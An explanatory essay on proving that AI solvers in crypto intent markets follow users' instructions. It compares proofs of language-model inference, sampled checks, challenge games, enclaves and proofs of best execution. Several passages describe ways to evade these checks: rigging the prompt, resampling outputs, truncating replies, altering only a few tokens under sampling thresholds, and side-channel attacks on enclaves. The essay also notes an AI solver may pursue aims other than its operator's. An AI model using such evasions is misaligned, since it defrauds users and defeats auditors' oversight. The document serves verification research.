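Cryptographic proofs can confirm a solver's claim that a particular language model chose its route, and by late 2026 they covered models large enough for a solver to use. But for a user waiting for 0.5174 WETH, the model's identity is probably the least useful of the things they might want proved.

### Three claims a solver could prove

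- **A named model ran on this input:** $y = F(W, x, k)$
- **The result satisfies the listed constraints:** $c(s, s') = true$ for every $c \in C$
- **No better execution existed among the stated venues:** $a(s, \bar{t}) \geq \max_{r \in R} a(s, r) - \varepsilon$

The claim about the model follows *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed. $W$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), $x$ for the prompt, $k$ for the random seed that helps pick each word, and $y$ for the output. The claim about constraints is the repaired equation 6, and the claim about best execution is the earlier inequality over routes.

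The claim about the model can hold when the other two fail, because its formula includes neither the user's constraints $C$ nor the routes $R$. For example, a solver that writes the prompt could leave out the pool that yields 0.520 WETH, or add a line preferring a pool that pays the solver a commission. The model would then run correctly on that prompt but pick a route worth 0.505 WETH. The solver could also run the model twenty times and submit the output it likes best, with a valid proof for that run. Sable prevents this repeated sampling by deriving the seed from a number the client supplies.

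A useful proof would have to show that the prompt matched the user's instruction and the state of the pools, and that the transaction matched the model's output. Even then, the model might choose badly. But the proof would show whether a firm had secretly replaced the model that earned its good record.

### How a proof of inference works

The solver first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to the model's weights. It then runs the model, records the intermediate numbers and commits to those too. Each step of the model becomes an equation between these numbers, and the proof system combines the equations into claims about very long sums.

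A method called sumcheck lets someone test such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the solver claims that

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} g(x) = v$$

where $g$ is a polynomial and $x$ runs over all strings of $n$ zeros and ones. The solver sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which is the same sum with the first position left open. The checker tests that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = v$, picks a random number $\alpha$, and asks the solver to show that the sum with $\alpha$ in the first position equals $g_1(\alpha)$. Each round removes one variable. After $n$ rounds a single value of $g$ remains, which the checker tests against the commitments.

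A solver that claims a false total has to send a false polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a random $\alpha$ almost always exposes the false one. Sable commits to about 117 billion numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a sum of that many terms takes only 37 rounds. In practice, the solver computes the "random" numbers by hashing its earlier messages, so the checker needn't be online. Solberg puts the error bound at $2^{-103}$.

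The user has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software, but not the solver. Trusting the software is a concern with FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team proved its protocol sound in a formal proof language, but does not guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match.

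A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge and hide the model's weights, but Sable's are not, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. A solver that proved one decision per CoW batch, every 30 seconds, would produce that many in under a week.

### From eight hours to a minute and a half

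Xia and colleagues cite earlier work in which zkLLM proved a full pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes and zkPyTorch took 150 seconds per token to generate proofs for Llama-3 8B. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the zkPyTorch figure is for a single processor core and comes from a preprint that doesn't describe its experimental setup.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives recent timings for another system, DeepProve, on ordinary processors. Solberg provides the figures for Sable and FlashProve.

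| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | One A100 GPU |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion | 1 token | 150 s | One processor core |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s | 32 processor threads |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion in use per token) | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | One H100 GPU |
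| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

At 150 seconds per token, a 200-token decision takes 30,000 seconds to prove, or over eight hours, while CoW's auction allows about two seconds. Sable can prove the same decision and a prompt of almost 3,900 tokens in a minute and a half. FlashProve takes longer to prove one decision, 223 seconds, because it reaches its rate of 110 tokens per second by proving a full batch at once.

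All of these are too slow for the auction, and so is the model itself. On Solberg's hardware, Qwen2.5 needs 1.3 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and 37 milliseconds for each further token, so a 200-token decision takes nearly nine seconds before proving begins.

The proof can arrive after the trade, though. The solver could commit to its model's output when it bids and supply the proof later if someone complains. A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. CoW pays the winner at most 15 cents for an order the size of the instruction in the running example, so proving every order would be expensive, but proving an occasional disputed order would not. Xia and colleagues, writing before Sable and FlashProve came out, called verification of language models infeasible. It now looks feasible for an auditor who can wait a few minutes, but still not for a live auction.

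Both new systems make large proofs: 18.8 megabytes for a FlashProve request and 135 megabytes for Sable's 4,096 tokens. Each takes an ordinary computer about 20 seconds to check. Both proofs are bigger than an Ethereum block, so a settlement contract can't check them directly. Solberg plans to add a smaller proof that somebody checked the large one correctly, but only parts of this system exist.

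### What the new proofs leave out

Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the order of the additions. A proof needs exact results, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 replies from conventional software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. To be able to prove a trading decision, a solver must therefore make it with the whole-number version, and that version's trading should be tested separately.

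FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for a hundred pools and their prices. Its main benchmark checks one token per request. Ticong reports that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to speed, but Solberg notes that this option accepts tokens other than the model's top choice. A truncated reply also passes. If the model wrote "use pool A, but only if it returns 0.5174 WETH", the solver could drop everything after "pool A" and still have a valid proof. Sable prevents this because its proof covers the rule for when the reply ends.

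Proving speeds are still improving quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same 400-billion-parameter model. It also gives a rate of 53 to 77 tokens per second for the company Attestable, which hasn't published its code. Proving still takes much more computing time than running the model. It takes 41 to 50 times as long for Sable compared with its own serving software, and roughly 70 to 95 times as long for FlashProve compared with a widely used alternative.

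### Checking a sample of the computation

A solver can reduce the computation needed for a proof by committing to the whole run and proving only randomly chosen parts. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a model's run takes 5.8 milliseconds, which would fit easily into an auction. The solver later reveals the values along a path through the network and the weights involved. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12 milliseconds to check. In the paper's measurements, zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

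Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, also uses sampling, and designs the checks to tolerate normal rounding so that the provider can keep its ordinary software. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, $k$ random samples catch it with probability

$$1 - (1-\sigma)^k$$

If half the computation is bad, the probability that 105 samples all miss the bad half is $2^{-105}$. A cheater who could make $2^{64}$ attempts would still succeed with a probability of only about $2^{-41}$.

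But under Song's default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. This may be tolerable for a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, since that would affect nearly all of the output. It's a poor fit for trading, because changing a minimum of 0.50 WETH to 0.48 may alter one token in 200, and a wrong address only a few more. Stricter thresholds need more samples (691 in each of three groups for a threshold of 10%), and a single wrong digit would still fall far below them. Song, an independent researcher, lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against.

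### Waiting for a challenge

Optimistic verification accepts a model's output unless somebody objects, as the UMA oracle does with claims. The solver posts its output with a deposit, and anyone who doubts it can run the model again. If the results differ, the two parties compare their intermediate results halfway through the computation, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on. About 30 rounds are enough to narrow a dispute over a billion steps to a single step, which a contract can execute before taking the loser's deposit.

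If nobody objects, the solver only has to run the model normally, so this takes far less computation than a proof. Xia and colleagues cite a demonstration with a 7-billion-parameter model on standard PCs without a GPU. The user has to trust that at least one honest party is watching and will challenge a wrong result. That party needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, so a firm that wants to keep its model private can't offer this to strangers. Both sides must also get identical results from identical inputs.

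The delay is also a problem for swaps. If settlement waits for the challenge period to end, the price will have moved. Otherwise, a successful challenge can only fine the solver after the trade has gone through. Optimistic verification of a solver's model is therefore a way to make penalties more accurate, but it still works only if someone checks the solver's work.

### Trusting the chip

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, like the one that runs OmniIntent's compiler, is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside it. When a program starts there, the chip signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the code, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user compares the fingerprint with that of a published program. Xia and colleagues report that bAI Fund runs its fund agents entirely inside enclaves.

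The slowdown can be small. Xia and colleagues describe a design that cut it from 26-fold to 1.09-fold for VGG-16, an image-recognition model. VGG-16 is tiny by current standards, but newer GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 have a secure mode. An enclave seems to be the only one of these methods that could be fast enough for a large model in a two-second auction.

Secure hardware can also cover more than the model. A sealed program could read the user's signed terms, fetch the pool balances, run a fixed routing method for comparison and refuse to sign any transaction that fails these checks. A user who trusted the chip would then have some evidence for all three claims. If the sealed program contains only the model, the solver still controls the prompt and what happens to the output.

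Song objects that secure hardware moves the user's trust to the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Researchers have broken Intel's SGX enclaves in this way. An enclave also depends on the solver's computer to deliver its messages, so the solver can withhold an unfavourable answer or, unless the design prevents it, restart the program and try again. These risks are acceptable for many small trades, but the compromise of a single manufacturer key could undermine every solver that relies on it.

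### Proving the result instead

The settlement contract can usually check constraints on a single blockchain itself, so a separate proof is unnecessary. A proof becomes useful when the contract can't check the facts directly. If a solver delivers WETH on Arbitrum, for example, a proof that an Arbitrum block contains the payment could replace the messenger's report, but the contract on Ethereum would still need a trustworthy record of Arbitrum's blocks.

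Proving a result also involves much less arithmetic than proving the reasoning behind it. Running a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens takes roughly 270 trillion additions and multiplications. *Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Optimal User Order Routing* reports a search that evaluated 3,434 candidate routes in a second. Even at a thousand operations per candidate, that search would take about 80 million times less arithmetic than running the model. The solver could also keep using its ordinary model without revealing it, because a proof about the trade doesn't depend on who or what suggested the trade.

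### What a proof of best execution would need

The claim means nothing until somebody fixes the venues, the moment and the kinds of route that count.

CoW's fair-price benchmark, EBBO, partly achieves this by listing five exchanges and eight intermediate tokens. If each exchange has one pool per pair, there are 5 direct routes and 5 × 8 × 5 = 200 indirect ones, not counting trades split across routes. Private dealers are harder to include because they would have to sign their quotes, and the solver would have to commit to the full list in advance so that it couldn't drop a better offer later.

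A solver can prove what a pool held as of a particular block, because each Ethereum block contains a hash of the ledger's state. The proof applies only to that block, so it could make an honest solver look dishonest if the price fell before settlement.

Proving that a route is the best could mean proving a search through every alternative. For splitting an order among pools there is a shortcut, based on a condition in the genetic-algorithm paper. If a pool holds $D$ dollars and $E$ ether, an extra dollar on top of a purchase of $q$ dollars buys

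$$\frac{E\,D}{(D+q)^2}$$

ether, ignoring fees. In the best split, this rate is the same in every pool the order uses, and no unused pool offers a higher one. Since each pool's rate only gets worse as the order grows, the reverse is also true when routes share no pools and gas doesn't matter: a split that passes this test can't be improved.

Suppose two pools each hold 100 ether and 300,000 dollars. If a solver buying ether with 15,000 dollars splits the money evenly between them, the next ether costs about 3,152 dollars in both pools, so no better split exists. If it sends 10,000 dollars to one and 5,000 to the other, the next ether costs about 3,203 dollars in the first and 3,101 in the second. The unequal prices show that the split is wrong, and the mistake costs the user about 0.013 ether, or 39 dollars. A checker can detect this with a few multiplications, without repeating the solver's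 search.

This test ignores gas fees. On a 1,500-dollar order, using both pools yields 0.00124 ether more than using one, worth less than 4 dollars. A swap in a simple pool takes about 150,000 units of gas, by the genetic-algorithm paper's estimate. At 20 gwei, the second swap adds 0.003 ether, or 9 dollars, in fees, so the user is better off with one pool, even though an even split would pass the test. Accounting for gas means deciding whether to use each pool, and 20 pools allow about a million combinations.

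A solver can avoid trying them all if the user accepts a small tolerance. It calculates the result of the best split as though the extra pool cost no gas. No real route can beat that result, so in this example the solver can prove that its one-pool trade is within 4 dollars of the best possible. The 4 dollars is the $\varepsilon$ in the inequality, and the user can decide whether it's small enough.

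A more modest claim is that the solver did no worse than some public routing program. The genetic-algorithm solver's fallback rule already aims at this. If $x_{DET}$ is the fixed method's route, $x^*$ the route the solver submits and $S$ the surplus, then

$$S(x^*) \geq S(x_{DET})$$

The guarantee is only as good as the fixed method, which often found no route in the simulations. The solver's own simulation also produces both sides of the inequality, so a user would need proof that the simulation used the right balances.

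There seems to be no published system that proves best execution across venues for a solver market. When the pools, the block and the routing program are all public, anyone can rerun the comparison between venues without cryptography, so a proof may be less necessary than it seems. It would be most useful when a contract has to act on the result immediately, or when the comparison includes quotes that dealers won't publish.

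## Why is research on verification still immature?

In May 2026, Xia and colleagues listed seven threats to systems that combine agents and blockchains, and the gaps in the defences against each. They classify unfaithful solvers under "Intent Deception" and describe the gap as "immature intent verification". This is one of their milder assessments, as they call two other threats "completely unexplored". A second table lists solver faithfulness among the properties that draft standards and prototypes partly address, but they say no deployed system fully satisfies any of their eight properties.

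They support this judgment with four claims about the field:

- All four standards for intents are drafts.
- They know of only one formal analysis of intent markets.
- No system handles more than one of translation, execution and proof.
- Nobody has systematically studied AI agents as writers or solvers of intents.

By late 2026, the first claim probably still held, as did the fourth for solvers. The second and third were too strong.

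### The draft standards

| Standard | Proposed | Latest recorded status | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-7521 | September 2023 | Draft, May 2026 | How a wallet approves an intent and in what order the steps run |
| ERC-7683 | 2024 | Draft, May 2026 | How solvers read orders from different protocols |
| ERC-7806 | November 2024 | Draft, May 2026 | How an ordinary account accepts a signed intent |
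| ERC-7845 | November 2024 | Draft, June 2026 | The form of a request from a wallet or assistant |

The May entries are from the survey, so any of those three standards could have advanced since. Two of them show little sign of progress. *ERC-7521* (Monn and Bengisu, 2023) proposed a general format for intents, but the last post about it on the developers' forum Ethereum Magicians dates from March 2024. The thread on *ERC-7806* (hellohanchen, 2024) received five replies and has had no posts since June 2025. This is weak evidence, because people can revise a standard without posting on the forum.

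In the version of ERC-7683 that Renieri describes, every order follows a common format. By June 2026, Ethereum's *ERC-7683* instead let each protocol keep its own format and supply a "resolver", a contract that translates its orders into a common form for solvers. One participant in the forum thread *ERC-7683* did not object to a shared standard for moving USDC between blockchains, but worried that it would crowd out innovation in more complex orders. Letting protocols keep their own formats may ease that problem.

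The new design could also help auditors, since one program could read orders from many protocols. However, it adds another translation step, which can introduce errors. If a resolver reports a minimum of 0.50 WETH when the order requires 0.5174, a solver could deliver too little and lose its payment.

A standard's draft status is less informative about verification than it seems. Xia and colleagues note that many drafts are already in production use, and CoW was running solver auctions before anyone proposed Ethereum's ERC-7521. Finalising the standards also wouldn't establish whether solvers follow users' instructions. Under ERC-7521, auditors mainly need to verify that nobody can hijack a user's wallet. Separate contracts, which any developer can register, have to check whether the user received the right tokens. ERC-7806 places no restrictions on how solvers execute intents.

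The sample code in ERC-7806 does not address faithfulness, because the user lists every step and the solver just runs them. As printed, the code would also reject any intent with a step besides paying the solver, because one check requires a position in the data, plus two, to be no greater than that same position, which is impossible. Nobody would lose tokens as a result, and a corrected version may exist elsewhere, but a single test run would have revealed the error.

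### Which gaps in the research remain?

The claim about formal analysis depends on what counts as an intent market. Xia and colleagues discuss *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* and related work on order flow auctions, including a finding that the more capable of two block builders earns disproportionately more. Their reference list leaves out Renieri's model of settlement, Zhang's model of solver rewards and Yuhjtman's definition of an honest solver. Including these three makes the theory look less sparse, but a large gap remains because none of them works out when a solver would profit from cheating a user. Renieri assumes honest solvers, Zhang explains which firms win orders, and Yuhjtman relies on token holders to judge suspicious omissions.

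OmniIntent is a counterexample to the claim that no system covers more than one step. Pan and colleagues published it in March 2026, two months before the survey. It combines a language for intents, a compiler and a way to execute the resulting transactions. The compiler's enclave can also provide evidence that the published compiler produced those transactions.

OmniIntent still doesn't prove that the result matches the user's words. In Pan and colleagues' example, an investment fund wants to buy "promising" NFTs within a budget. The compiled list of transactions includes a call to buy an NFT but no runtime constraint on the purchase, so a reviewer can confirm that the compiler ran but has no condition for testing whether the NFT was promising.

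Xia and colleagues argue that building this chain first requires practical proofs of what a language model computed. This order seems wrong, since researchers could work on proofs of results without waiting for proofs of inference. The survey also links two open problems to solver faithfulness, the full chain and the behaviour of competing agents, but lists neither among the problems with the highest impact or those that are most accessible.

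There has been more progress on AI agents that write intents. *Intent2Tx*, *DeFiFlowBench* and Arbiter, none of which the survey cites, each test part of the path from a user's words to a transaction. But there still seems to be no systematic study of AI agents as solvers. Xia and colleagues explain that such a study would be hard because game theory usually assumes players with known aims, whereas an AI solver learns its strategy, can change it while competing, and may pursue something other than its operator's goal. The experiments with learning traders and prediction markets only partly address this gap, because their agents weren't filling users' orders.

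### Nobody records what users meant

The field is immature partly because it is new, with much of the relevant research dating from 2026. But CoW DAO has had written rules against harmful solver behaviour since 2022, and there still seems to be no public collection of trades in which a solver went against a user's instruction.

The most basic obstacle is probably that nobody keeps the necessary records. This is an inference from how researchers have built their test sets, and no study has established it. *ERC-7845* (Goodary, Wickens and Khoury, 2024) gives the example "Hey smart speaker, swap my Shiba Inu for Pillar". The user does not give a minimum price or deadline, or say whether to sell the whole balance, so the assistant has to fill in these details. If the user is unhappy afterwards, the blockchain shows the trade but not whether the assistant misunderstood the request.

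A useful record would include the user's words, the signed order, the state of the market and the user's opinion of the result, but publishing it would raise privacy problems. Xia and colleagues warn that an agent's activity on a blockchain already reveals its owner's intentions, holdings and trading strategy. They know of no standard that reconciles privacy with the transparency auditors need. Researchers could avoid some of these privacy problems by paying volunteers to trade small amounts and explain what they wanted.

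Even then, they might find very few violations. If one order in 1,000 violates the user's instruction, a sample of 3,000 orders would contain about three violations, with a 5% chance of containing none. Finding 13,500 violations, the number in INTENT-TX-18K, would take 13.5 million orders. CoW would need more than four and a half years to handle that many at its May 2026 rate, and somebody would still have to recognise each violation.

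### The cost of inventing violations

Given these numbers, it was reasonable for Yao and colleagues to create violations by altering valid transactions. Their method is documented, but nobody knows how much it inflates their results because nobody has a comparable set of real violations.

Research on using language models to find security flaws in smart contracts gives a rough idea of the risk. Xia and colleagues compare the best results reported by developers, which miss about 2% of flaws, with evaluations they consider independent, which miss about 40%. LLM-SmartAudit was 98% accurate on a benchmark covering ten common kinds of flaw, whereas LLMBugScanner achieved 60% on 108 contracts with publicly catalogued flaws. These are different systems, and LLMBugScanner was allowed five guesses per contract, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difficulty of the tests. But if Arbiter's miss rate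 on CoW rose by as much, it would accept 40 out of 100 violations instead of 2.

People who test contract auditors at least have real failures to work with. The system PropertyGPT, for example, found the vulnerabilities exploited in 17 of 24 real attacks. Large losses also tend to produce detailed public accounts. When the lending protocol Moonwell lost $1.78 million in February 2026, it published a summary that traced the loss to a price feed that had mistakenly valued the token cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

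Some failures in solver markets have been documented publicly, such as the Aave swap and CoW's surplus-shifting episode. But smaller failures rarely leave researchers anything to study, because users may never notice them. A user who gets 0.518 WETH instead of 0.520, for example, has lost only about 0.4% of the trade.

### How much do solvers hide?

Solvers have a reason to keep their methods private, since a rival could copy a better way of finding routes. There is some evidence of secrecy among related projects, as only three of the 20 AI agent projects that Xia and colleagues examined had public code repositories on GitHub. This doesn't measure secrecy among solvers, however, because ten of the projects provided infrastructure, four were games and only two were in decentralised finance. Even public code may omit a firm's trading strategy or its model's weights.

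The evidence from solver markets is more direct but also incomplete. *RediSwap*, for example, had to infer where UniswapX's solvers got their tokens.

Secrecy explains the lack of research on AI solvers better than it explains the lack of research on results. Zhang compared prices across 333,264 trades without access to any solver's code. But outsiders can't compare AI solvers with conventional ones if they don't know which firms use AI. They also can't tell whether a change in results came from the market or a new model.

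### Each discipline studies its own stage

Xia and colleagues say that researchers in this area come from security, systems, cryptography, economics and law, and often lack a common frame of reference. They base this on their impression of the literature rather than a survey of researchers, but the studies support it.

Economists study how solvers bid once an order exists, so they can take the user's limit price as given. Renieri's formal model assumes that solvers' plans are honest. Yao and colleagues, working with language models, compare a transaction with the user's words but don't search for a better route.

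Each assumption makes its study more manageable, but together they can let an error go unnoticed. In the earlier example, an app quotes a poor route at 0.505 WETH, so the signed minimum is only 0.5025 and a solver can deliver 0.503. The settlement is valid, and a checker that accepts the quote would find that the slippage limit was respected. An economist who measures surplus above the limit price would record a small gain for the user, even though the user could have received 0.520. To catch the mistake, somebody has to question the quote, which all three approaches can treat as given.

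It is less clear whether this division causes the immaturity or is just typical of a young field. OmniIntent suggests that combining stages is possible, since one team of five designed the language, the compiler and the execution system. Testing whether the result served the user would also require economists and real users, which would make the project larger and harder to organise.

### Protocols can manage without an answer

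A solver market can be profitable without knowing whether its users get the best available result. CoW relies on the minimum amounts users sign for, competition between solvers and occasional refunds, which prevent or repay the losses users would notice most. Better verification would mainly uncover small shortfalls, and CoW would have to pay for the research and perhaps publicise its own failings. Users would benefit most, but each would gain too little to justify paying for a study.

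This explanation is also an inference, because no protocol appears to have said that it avoids such research for commercial reasons. CoW publishes its reward rules and describes some of its own monitoring failures, which would be odd if it wanted to hide problems. Lack of pressure seems a more likely reason, since even Zhang's study could have missed a shortfall of a few basis points.

Xia and colleagues describe similar behaviour in how firms choose proof technology. Firms are adopting secure hardware because it works now, and the survey warns that the industry is "converging on the weakest trust model by default". The 20 projects it sampled had raised more than 112 million dollars by February 2026, but it places only two, Olas and AgentFi, in the layer concerned with intents. Olas coordinates groups of agents, and AgentFi gives agents wallets inside NFTs. The survey doesn't describe either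 as checking a solver's work against a user's instruction.

Nava, which sells Arbiter, has raised $8.3 million, which suggests that investors will fund some verification. But Recall, one of the 20 projects, has raised $42 million, more than five times as much. Recall's users back the agents they expect to perform well, and it ranks agents by measures such as risk-adjusted return. An agent can score well on these without ever following anyone's instructions.
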